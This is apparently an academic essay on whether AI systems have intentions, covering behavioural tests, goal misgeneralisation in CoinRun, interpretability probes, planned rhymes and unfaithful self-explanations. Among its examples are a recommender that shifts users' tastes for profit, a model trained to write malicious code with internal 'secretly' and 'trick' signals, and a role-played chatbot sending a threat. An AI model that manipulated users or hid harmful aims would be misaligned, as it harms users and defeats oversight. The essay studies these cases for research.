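| Case | A now | B now | Shift later | A against B | A against B with the shift guaranteed | Was the shift intended? |
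|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 to 6 | 9 to 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 to 6 | 8 to 6 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 12 to 6 | 12 to 10 | Yes, together with the money now |

In the third case, as in the second, the recommender would still show A if the shift were guaranteed. B would earn 12, the same as A, only if both the shift and the immediate 8 were guaranteed. Like Alice, the recommender had two reasons. An investigator who guaranteed only the shift and saw no change would wrongly conclude that the shift was a side effect.

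The log is identical in all three cases, recording that the recommender showed A and the user's tastes shifted. Whether the recommender intended the shift depends entirely on its utilities, which aren't in the log. An investigator who assumes that it values only immediate earnings will conclude that the shift was a side effect, while one who assumes that it also values later earnings may conclude that the shift was intended. Without evidence for these assumptions, neither investigator has learned anything about the recommender.

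### Choices that the analyst makes

The definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which also depends on whether some other act would have been at least as good if certain outcomes had been fixed. To identify which particular result the agent intended, they add the condition that it must be the best one the agent thought possible.

Ward and colleagues object to that addition with their own example of a recommender, which earns a reward whenever someone watches a video. Some users fall asleep with the app running, and this brings the highest reward, although the recommender can do nothing to cause it. Under the earlier definition, the recommender counts as intending people to watch only in the cases where they are asleep. The newer definition attributes that intention only when the recommender's choice of video made them watch, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by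 intention.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge how much their verdicts depend on the analyst's choices, including which alternatives to compare the act with. In their example, Daniel can fund a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics or one with 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school or clinic at 1, and running either programme costs him 1. He picks the first, which is worth 8 to him, over the second, which is worth 6. If the analyst counts the second programme as an alternative, Daniel would switch to it if the 5 schools were guaranteed whichever programme he chose, so by their definition he intended only the schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intended both the schools and the clinics, which seems right.

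The analyst must also choose how to divide what happened into events. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track where it will hit one man, and hitting him stops it before it reaches five others. If the analyst treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the agent intended the collision but not the death, because a guaranteed death without a collision wouldn't have stopped the trolley. If the analyst instead models a single event, in which the man's death stops the trolley, the agent intended the death.

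The recommender's owner could take advantage of this by analysing related effects separately. Suppose the shift in tastes makes users watch more angry videos and also makes them angrier. If the owner separates these effects and only the watching brings in money, the recommender counts as intending the watching, and the anger is a side effect. If an outside investigator treats them as one change, the recommender counts as intending both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating two events as one if the agent couldn't imagine one without the other. This is sensible for people but hard to apply to a recommender without knowing how it represents its users.

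### Changing the world and watching

Ward and colleagues also give a definition that doesn't need the agent's utilities. The tester fixes an outcome in the agent's surroundings and checks whether the agent behaves differently. If it does, and no smaller change would have had that effect, the agent *behaviourally intended* the outcome. Engineers could test the recommender this way by building simulated users whose tastes shift no matter which video they see. A recommender in the first case would learn to show B, but one in the second would keep showing A.

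They prove that the two definitions are equivalent under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a best policy for its goals however the tester changes its surroundings, and it must depart from its alternative policy only when doing so gives a strictly better result. No real system is known to meet the first condition perfectly. The less a system resembles such an agent, the less a change in its behaviour shows about its goals.

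Their best example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers trained a program on this version and then put the coin directly in front of it. The program still went to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for the program to go there, although the designers had rewarded it only for getting the coin. A second program, trained on levels with the coin in many places, did change course for the coin.

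Nobody could have discovered this about the first program by reading the reward function. It also shows why the utilities in the recommender example can't just be taken from the company's accounts, since a system trained to earn money may have learned to pursue something that only coincided with earning money during training. Ward and colleagues conclude that the first program did not intend to get the coin. They add that the definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which would be infeasible, and that without those checks the test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

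Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had been translating to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. The extra sentence named the explosive, so GPT-4 may only then have recognized what the text was about, or the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee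 that the user would know how to make the explosive. Engineers can change simulated users' tastes without changing anything else, but a tester can't change the facts a prompt describes without also changing its words.

### Passing the test without an intention

A thermostat switches the heating off if a log fire has already warmed the room, so it passes the behavioural test for intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test may lead us to ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, but they answer that doing so is more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent. This position is reasonable, but it means that the test measures something thermostats have to a small degree and does not establish that a system has a commitment.

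Davidson's climber, whose grip loosened from nerves, is a worse problem for the test. If the other man had been certain to come off the rope anyway, the climber would not have been tempted to drop him, and his hands would probably have held. Because his behaviour changes when the fall is guaranteed, the test wrongly counts the fall as intended.

Ward and colleagues' theorem covers only robustly optimal agents, so it doesn't apply to the climber, whose nerves loosened his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss him and correctly conclude that he didn't intend to let go. Under their definition, a person can intend an act only if another was possible, and they argue that he had no alternative by the time he let go. But the analyst has to decide that he had no alternative before applying the definition, so the definition can't settle whether he chose to let go, which is the point in doubt.

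Instead of guaranteeing the outcome, a tester can also block the usual way of reaching it. If the rope had been tied to the climber's harness, a man who meant to drop his partner would have looked for a knife to cut it, while a nervous man would only have trembled. Similarly, if a recommender shows A in order to shift tastes, it should find another way to shift them when engineers remove A. The two tests are best used together, because a system that stops when its supposed goal is guaranteed may still have no other way of pursuing it.

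The loan program fails even the easier test. If a rich uncle promised to repay the woman's loan, refusing her would no longer avoid a loss, but the program would still refuse her, as it does when she finds a better job. If the lender retrained the program on past loans that uncles had always repaid, the new version would approve everyone. In that case, the lender and its training program would have adapted, but the version that refused her would not have.

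### Three agents that behave alike

No number of interventions can settle every question about a machine's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* while studying the opposite problem, how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They split an agent into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour. A rational planner picks the best act for the goal, but a planner can also be biased, forgetful or perverse. They show that every goal is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner.

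Three agents would all behave exactly like the recommender in the first case:

- A rational agent that likes money shows A, because 9 is more than 6. When the shift is guaranteed it shows B, because 10 is more than 9.
- An anti-rational agent hates money and always picks the option that is worst by its own standards. It shows A because −9 is worse than −6, and when the shift is guaranteed it shows B because −10 is worse than −9.
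- An agent with no goal follows a fixed rule: show A, unless the user's tastes are going to shift anyway, in which case show B.

Guaranteeing the shift gives the same result for all three agents. So would any other test of their behaviour, because the second agent's two minus signs always cancel out, and the third agent's rule can include whatever the first would do in each new situation. But under the definition that uses utilities, only the rational agent intended the shift. The other two intended nothing, because B was better all along by the anti-rational agent's own standards and just as good to the agent with no goal.

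Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the goal and the planner. Given a program for any believable pair, a few more lines of code can work out the resulting behaviour and describe it as the rule of an agent with no goal. Putting a minus sign on both the goal and the planner takes even less code. So the strange explanations are never much longer than the simplest one, at least in any ordinary programming language.

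They also argue, less formally, that the true explanation of a human being would be much longer than the strange ones. It would have to list people's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument may not apply to a recommender, whose designers wrote down what they were training it to do.

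Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply to the problem is that observers have to add "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what other people want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions, which can't have come from observation alone.

Ward and colleagues can infer intentions from behaviour because they assume that the agent is robustly optimal, which rules out the anti-rational agent in advance. Under that assumption, interventions narrow down the possible intentions, since guaranteeing the shift distinguishes a recommender in the first case from one in the second. Without it, interventions only reveal more behaviour that all three agents would produce.

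The assumption is easier to defend for some systems than for others. Training a recommender to earn money favours versions that earn more, so it would be strange if this produced a system that tries to lose money and keeps failing. A system that follows a fixed rule is a much more likely result. A program that always heads for the end of a CoinRun level may have the end of the level as its goal, or it may just follow a rule of moving right.

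The difference between having a goal and following a rule matters to anyone who acts on the description. A follower of Dennett would say that the agent has a goal, since all three descriptions predict the same behaviour, and it seems perverse to deny this if the shortest way to write the rule is "work out which video earns more and show it". But a machine that served people by pursuing the exact opposite of what they wanted would be a disaster, even if its theory of them predicted everything they did.

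### Counting what an agent goes on to do

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, try to measure an agent's intentions by observing its behaviour alone, without seeing its internal workings. To map the behaviour, they sort what they observe into a limited number of states, such as "holding an onion in front of an empty pot". Then they count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each new state.

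A human observer next proposes a desire, which consists of a set of states and an action to perform there. The agent's intention to fulfil the desire *d* from a state *s* is defined as the probability that it will do so:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } \tau)$$

Each *τ* is a route from *s* to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, and *a<sub>d</sub>* is the action that would fulfil it. The observer also picks a threshold, and may say that the agent has the intention if the probability reaches it. With a lower threshold, the observer can explain more of what the agent does, but more of the explanations are wrong.

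Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup. They recorded 1,500 games for each map. In one state, an agent stood at a finished pot of soup with a dish in its hands. Its intention to serve the soup was 0.505, just over the threshold of 0.5, so under this method the agent counted as intending to serve. The figure was low because the agent's partner was standing near the dishes and often fetched one too, in which case the agent tended to leave the serving to the partner.

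With a threshold of 0.51, the same agent in the same kitchen would have had no intention to serve. Ordinary intentions don't depend on a threshold like this. The woman who intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday still intends to if fog gives her flight only an even chance of leaving. A marble released at the rim of a bowl will almost certainly end up at the bottom, but nobody thinks it intends to.

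Montese (2026) makes a related criticism in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. The number depends on both how much the agent wants an outcome and how achievable the outcome is, so a high value may mean only that the outcome is easy. She proposes comparing it with a "potential intention", the highest probability the agent could reach if it always chose the best actions for fulfilling the desire. If an agent has a value of 0.5 and the maximum is 0.55, it is doing nearly all it can, but if the maximum is 1, it is probably pursuing something else.

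The comparison helps with fog but not with side effects. If an observer proposes "shift the user's tastes" as a desire, a recommender that always shows A will get the maximum score of 1, whether the shift earns it 4 or nothing. The map records what the recommender does and what tends to follow, and both are the same in the first and second cases. To tell the two cases apart, the observer would have to change the environment and see whether the recommender still showed A.

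Policy graphs therefore presuppose intentions in two ways. The observer supplies the list of desires, so a desire that nobody has thought of can't appear in the results. The method also counts an agent as intending to fulfil a desire if it does so often enough. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concede that some agents may not have explicit intentions. They defend the attributions as useful, reliable and easy to understand, and the attributions can be all three when used as forecasts. For example, "It will probably serve the soup" can be tested, and would help a partner decide whether to fetch a dish.

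It is less clear that the method answers "why?". Montese has applied it to real driving data, and she gives the example of a car that brakes as another vehicle cuts in. The explanation is that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and that stopping served that intention. This means that cars in that state usually went on to avoid a collision and that braking made this more likely. Both statements could be true of a car that brakes for any large object without comparing aims.

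### Scoring intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score for whole systems. Their Functional Intentionality Test has five parts:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting things without a prompt
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
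- coherence, or fitting means to ends consistently

Evaluators score each part from 0 to 4 and average the scores. An average below 1 puts a system at level 0, and 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a program that drafts commercial contracts, revises them without being asked and keeps track of the client's risks over several drafts. They estimate its score at about 3.0, or level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

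One proposed test defines intentionality as the behavioural profile that it measures, so a system with a high score has intentionality by definition. The test is not claimed to detect intentions in the ordinary sense. Nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would give the same system similar scores. The proposal also includes a warning that a system might display more structure during an evaluation than it would in use.

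Weighting the scores equally also hides differences between systems. A system with 3 points for everything averages 3.0, and so does one with 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second would pursue its objective persistently without anticipating any consequences, so it calls for different precautions. Chiappetta and Mahari's recommendation to look at the separate scores when deciding what to restrict, for example by cutting a system's memory to reduce its commitment over time, is more useful than the average.

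The score describes a system's general capabilities, not what it was trying to do on a particular occasion. Two recommenders with the same memory that plan equally far ahead could get the same score, even if one showed A to shift users' tastes and the other showed it to earn money that day. A company could reasonably use the score to decide how closely to supervise them, but to tell them apart it would still have to run them on users whose tastes were going to shift anyway.

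## Whether language models contain anything like intentions

Running the two recommenders on those users would reveal more of their behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would still apply. A system that pursues money, one that aims to avoid money but always picks the worst option for that aim, and one that follows a fixed rule could all behave in the same way. The next step is to look inside the system. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because researchers with access to the model can record every number it computes, change some of them, and see how that affects what it writes.

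### Two kinds of interpreter

In 1973 Davidson asked how someone could work out, from scratch, what another person believes, wants and means. He called this radical interpretation, and he allowed the interpreter to use only the person's behaviour, including speech. A year later David Lewis replied with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares the two projects and adds a third for computers, in which the interpreter knows the program, its internal states and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

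The extra facts would solve part of the problem of the three recommenders. An engineer looking inside the recommender that follows a fixed rule would find situations and responses but no estimate of what each video would earn. The recommender that hates money would contain two reversals that cancel out, one in how it scores the videos and one in how it uses the scores. She could describe it as hating money and choosing badly, or as liking money in a roundabout way. More measurements wouldn't help her decide, because a number inside a machine counts as a measure of liking only if the machine chooses the options where that number is high.

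### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would list a machine's beliefs, goals and similar states as they change. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each one combines an attitude, such as believing or wanting, with a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers points out that a system believing that lenders often refuse a certain group of people is different from it having this as a goal.

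In Chalmers's short chess example, the log records the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. An extended version, which he calls reason logging, would also link each entry to the earlier entries that helped produce it. Such a log would work fairly well for Davidson's climber. It would list the climber's wish to be rid of the weight and his belief about how to do it, but no goal of loosening his grip. The missing goal would be a good sign that he didn't drop his partner on purpose.

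Chalmers grants that nobody has a broad and reliable way to produce such a log. One method is the probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They used probes to read from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activity so that it represented one square as white instead of black, the network made moves that suited a white piece there.

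Probing works for beliefs about the board because the researchers can check the results against the real board. Goals are harder to probe for. Training a probe for the goal of winning would require examples of systems already sorted by whether they have that goal. Chalmers accepts that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals without such independent information.

Names can also make a state look more like a goal than it is. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in one of the company's Claude models that was active when the model flattered people, and they labelled it "sycophancy". Chalmers notes that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the aim of flattering anyone. A person who read "sycophancy: active" in a log could easily conclude that the model intended to flatter, when it may only have a habit of doing so.

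Some people object that a machine without a mind can't have propositional attitudes. Chalmers answers that researchers can use broader notions of goal and representation that don't require a mind, and he is willing to say that a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. This avoids the dispute, but "goal" in a log of such attitudes would then imply much less than "intention" does in ordinary speech.

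### Why the labels depend on behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal evidence can support even the simpler labels, such as belief. Researchers usually conclude that a model has beliefs when they find an internal state with the typical features of belief, but other states can have the same features. During a trial, for example, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the situation, since acceptance varies with what is practically at stake and belief shouldn't. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones would probably respond to both belief and acceptance. It might even be detecting what experts widely believe rather than what is true, because these are mostly the same sentences.

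Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with what a model does across many kinds of conversation. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover that birds fly by studying only an ostrich feather.

They are right about the labels, since even the engineer with the money-hating recommender had to consider what it did with its scores. But interpreting behaviour also requires internal evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that combines the two. Its method identifies words that a model's internal activity would tend to make it write, now or later, whether or not it ever writes them. The researchers gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the method found the word "Spanish" in its internal activity whatever they asked it to do next. They then replaced the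 internal "Spanish" with "French". The model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

The same internal word guided the model's work on one task and only accompanied it on the other, and nobody could have told which by reading the word. The paper also reports finding "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, and it describes these words as internal signatures of the model's intentions. They may be, but a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the model is planning a trick or recognising one. The same method also picks up a model's recognition that a web page contains an attempt to manipulate it.

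### A rhyme before the line

The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completed a rhyming couplet. The model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, so it could have started the second line of the couplet and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end. Anthropic has said that its researchers first guessed something like this. They found instead that patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

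Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed both patterns and activated one for "green", taken from another poem. Doing this at the line break made the model likely to end the line differently, but doing it at any other word had no effect.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. They looked for the patterns in a simplified copy of the model, which reproduces its activity imperfectly and which they say gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions are better evidence than the patterns because they change the original model, not the copy.

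Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, changed the rhymes of many models in a similar way, including some with only a billion parameters. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, in which one internal state must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases. They represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it instead of "a", and their output changes when researchers remove that representation. On couplets, models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Steering models towards a word brought out more planning, so steering experiments may exaggerate how much models plan without steering.

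### Checking the rhyme against Bratman

A planned rhyme best fits the last of the three roles that Bratman gives an intention, which are settling the matter, ruling out conflicting plans and prompting reasoning about means. In another couplet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that replacing the planned "fight" with "light" made the model write "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned ending also affected the wording before it. By contrast, the climber's wish made his hands slip but didn't lead him to choose a means of dropping his partner.

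It is less clear that the model had settled on an ending. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and only one could end the line. In this respect the planned words look more like wants, which often conflict, than like intentions.

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, reaches a similar verdict in a paper called *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?* As Friedman and Duede summarise it, he checks for five marks of intention:

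- The state has the function of making the world match its content.
- It can concern something well in the future.
- Its content can be abstract, so that more than one outcome would satisfy it.
- It involves commitment of the kind that Bratman describes.
- It belongs to a wider system of plans.

Williams applies these marks to internal patterns for coming words, such as "rabbit", and to function vectors. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues discovered these vectors by giving models a few examples of a task. A small number of components carried a compact representation of the task, and when they inserted it into unrelated text, the model performed the task there too. Williams thinks that both kinds of state can be abstract, can concern words at least ten steps ahead, and plausibly have the function of making the output match their content. He finds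 commitment and planning more doubtful, because endings that the model doesn't use still influence how it writes the line, and the states constrain one another without fully excluding rivals. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

Friedman and Duede reply that people also let rejected options influence them. The woman flying to San Francisco might buy a refundable ticket in case she has to take the train. This fallback affects how she carries out her plan, yet she is fully committed to flying. Perhaps "habit" is a fallback for the model in the same way.

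This is a good reply, but it depends on "habit" being a fallback, which the experiments haven't established. The woman won't consider the train again unless something goes wrong with the flight. To find out whether "habit" works like that, researchers could force a word into the middle of the line that makes "rabbit" absurd, and see whether "habit" takes over then and only then. If the two words compete until the end of the line, neither is a fallback, because the model hasn't adopted a first plan.

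*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Rekers et al., 2026) lists another of the roles Bratman gives intentions: agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed. A couplet is too short to test this, but other research on internal words offers hints of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "halfway" and "done" active while it counted to five, and "damn" appeared when a model failed to suppress a thought that its instructions had forbidden. Tracking also involves responding to failure, as when someone who intends to get to San Francisco misses her flight and looks for another one.

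In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, Williams says the question may have no clear yes-or-no answer, because a state can have some features of an intention and lack others. This seems the most accurate description of the planned rhyme. It guides the line towards an ending, which is more than the loan program does, but nobody has shown that the model is committed to that ending.

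### An agent looking for a square

A model has little opportunity to pursue a goal while writing a couplet. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a longer task, crossing a grid with walls to reach a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the model ten times on each.

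The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. In some other grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. Then the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model nearly always reached the goal, but it also picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its few wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

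So the key attracted the model, but we can't tell why from the moves alone. The model may have acquired something like a desire for keys. It may have gone for the key as if there were still a door to open, because the instructions explained the symbols for both. Or the letter K may have pulled it off course without being part of any goal, as a crying child might make a driver drift out of his lane. Probing the model's internal map for a door would help distinguish the first two explanations.

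Arghal and colleagues used probes to decode a rough version of such a map from the model's activity, with approximate positions for the model and the goal. They also decoded plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with both the map and the plans. Davidson's interpreter lacks this sort of evidence. If the model turns left when the goal is on the right, it may be heading for something else, or it may be heading for the goal but have its position wrong. An observer who sees only the move has to guess. If the decoded map puts the goal on the left, the second explanation is more likely.

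The probes recovered more of the map and longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning than afterwards, when its activity was mostly about the next move. That needn't count against an intention to reach the goal, since a person driving home also attends mainly to the next turning. The set-up also makes commitment hard to detect, because the model always has the whole grid available. It could work out the best route afresh at each step and still travel in a steady line, without keeping to a decision. A better test would open a second route of equal length halfway through. A planner in Bratman's sense would normally carry on as before, while for a system that recalculated every time, nothing would favour the old route.

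### Representing the world and acting on it

The grid results fit the position Goldstein and Levinstein take on language models generally in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They assume that beliefs, desires and intentions require both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They draw five conditions for representation from rival theories: internal states should carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have arisen through some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

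A network trained only to predict Othello moves from lists of moves came to represent the board, which is a good way to predict them. This is a strong counterexample to critics who have called language models "stochastic parrots", which learn only to predict the next word and so don't have to represent anything beyond words.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious about dispositions to act. In their sense, a chatbot has goals only if its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting those goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. Friedman and Duede would also question the first half of the argument, because a state can meet several of the five conditions and still be acceptance instead of belief. That difference would matter for predicting how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, but it wouldn't refute the conclusion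 that the model represents something.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks that language models lack an essential ingredient of agency. His conclusion concerns moral responsibility, and he argues for it from four premises:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it has to be able to take its actions as its own.
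3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have no such states and can't take actions as their own.

The second premise depends on a distinction between intrinsic and derived meaning. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading means something to the people who use it but not to the thermometer. Keshet holds that language models, like thermometers, have only derived meaning.

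The title refers to how a model produces text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a random draw usually picks one. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, so the model may appear to be making a choice. Keshet argues that randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. He adds that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and that it can't reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

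He is right about the random draw, but any choice the model makes would be in how it arrives at the probabilities before the draw. Lindsey and colleagues produced the rabbit couplet without randomness, by always taking the most probable word, and still found the planned endings. The model's activity at the line break partly explains those probabilities.

Functionalists offer the strongest reply to the fourth premise. They hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of what causes it and what it causes, so a machine with the right internal organisation would have such states. Keshet answers that equivalent inputs and outputs don't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about the causes and effects of internal states, which the rhyme and Othello experiments examine. Keshet also says that functional organisation is insufficient without intrinsic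 meaning, which functionalists dispute. He needs a further argument for that claim. Pointing out that models work by statistics doesn't provide one, since a description of a brain in terms of firing neurons doesn't mention meaning either.

His complaint about promises is harder to answer. Peters observed that a loan officer who has given a reason feels some pressure to live up to it in the next case. A model that writes a defence of keeping promises in one conversation and of breaking them in the next is under no such pressure if nothing carries over between the two. This is a good reason not to treat what it wrote in the first conversation as a commitment. It doesn't show that the model had no intention within either conversation, because one can intend something without being morally responsible for it, as a toddler does when reaching for a biscuit.

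### The model or the character

Goldstein and Levinstein remark that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot that a company builds on it. The difference matters because one model can produce the words of many characters. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that people should think of a chatbot as playing a role. He and his colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may write that it has thought of an object, answer every question, and finally name one that fits the answers. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which suggests that it had never settled on either.

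An actor who plays Othello doesn't share his intention to kill Desdemona. A language model that writes Othello's lines has to represent that intention in some form to write them well, and the representation may guide the words as closely as a real intention guides a speaker. Even proof that the representation controls the output would therefore not show that the model itself has the intention.

An intention represented inside a model may also be the user's. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent what a user is trying to achieve with a message more reliably than they act on it. A probe can find the user's intent in the model's activity several layers before the layer where it drives the reply. Sometimes the model still answers the literal words, but researchers can make it respond to the intent by amplifying the pattern that represents it. A careless investigator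 could mistake this pattern for the model's own intention.

The comparison with actors fails in one respect, because an actor has intentions of his own behind the role, such as earning a living, whereas on the role-play view there may be nobody with aims of any kind behind the chatbot's characters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains some evidence on whether there is. Developers train a model first on a huge range of text and then to behave as a helpful assistant. After the second stage, words that suit the assistant, such as words for concern about safety, appear in the model's internal representations while it is still reading the user's message. The word "fictional" appears there when the model plays somebody else, and "BUT" appears when researchers write the start of a reply that goes against the assistant's preferences.

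So the assistant seems to stay in place while the model plays other parts, much as an actor does. Shanahan could answer that the assistant is also a character, the one that training has reinforced most. That may well be true, but a character that keeps the same preferences across many conversations has the stable dispositions that Goldstein and Levinstein were looking for, so its intentions would be worth knowing about whatever produces it. They would also have real effects. An actor playing Othello controls his hands, so he doesn't kill the woman playing Desdemona. But if a chatbot has access to an email account and the character it is playing sends a threat, a real person receives it.

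Researchers could test whose intention it is by changing only the role. They could ask Claude to continue the line about the carrot as a poet who despises rhyme. If "rabbit" were no longer active at the line break, the plan would belong to the role the model was playing. If "rabbit" were still active there but the model wrote a different ending, the plan would not depend on the role, and it would look more like a habit of the model than anyone's intention.

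## Whether a model's own account of its reasons can be believed

Nobody can ask the loan program why it refused the woman. If the lender had used a language model, she could have asked, and it would probably have answered that people on low incomes miss more payments. It would also have answered if she had then asked why that mattered, or whether her new job made a difference. Graff looked for answers like these in explainable AI and couldn't find them.

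The model might have given the same explanation even if the applicant's postcode had decided the matter. It learned from text in which people explain their decisions, so it can write a good explanation of a refusal whatever the cause. Three questions about such an explanation are easily confused: whether it is faithful to what caused the refusal, whether it cites something that counts in favour of the decision, and whether it binds the model when the next application arrives, as Peters thinks an officer's explanation often binds her.

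### People who explain themselves wrongly

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked the first of these questions about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

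In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

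Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a response work out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than consult a memory of what went on in their heads. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The best evidence for this comes from a study in which students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* where a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected people, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description thought it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same thing, so having had the experience gave people no advantage over guessing.

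In 2005 Petter Johansson and others described an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice. They then explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes mentioning features that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

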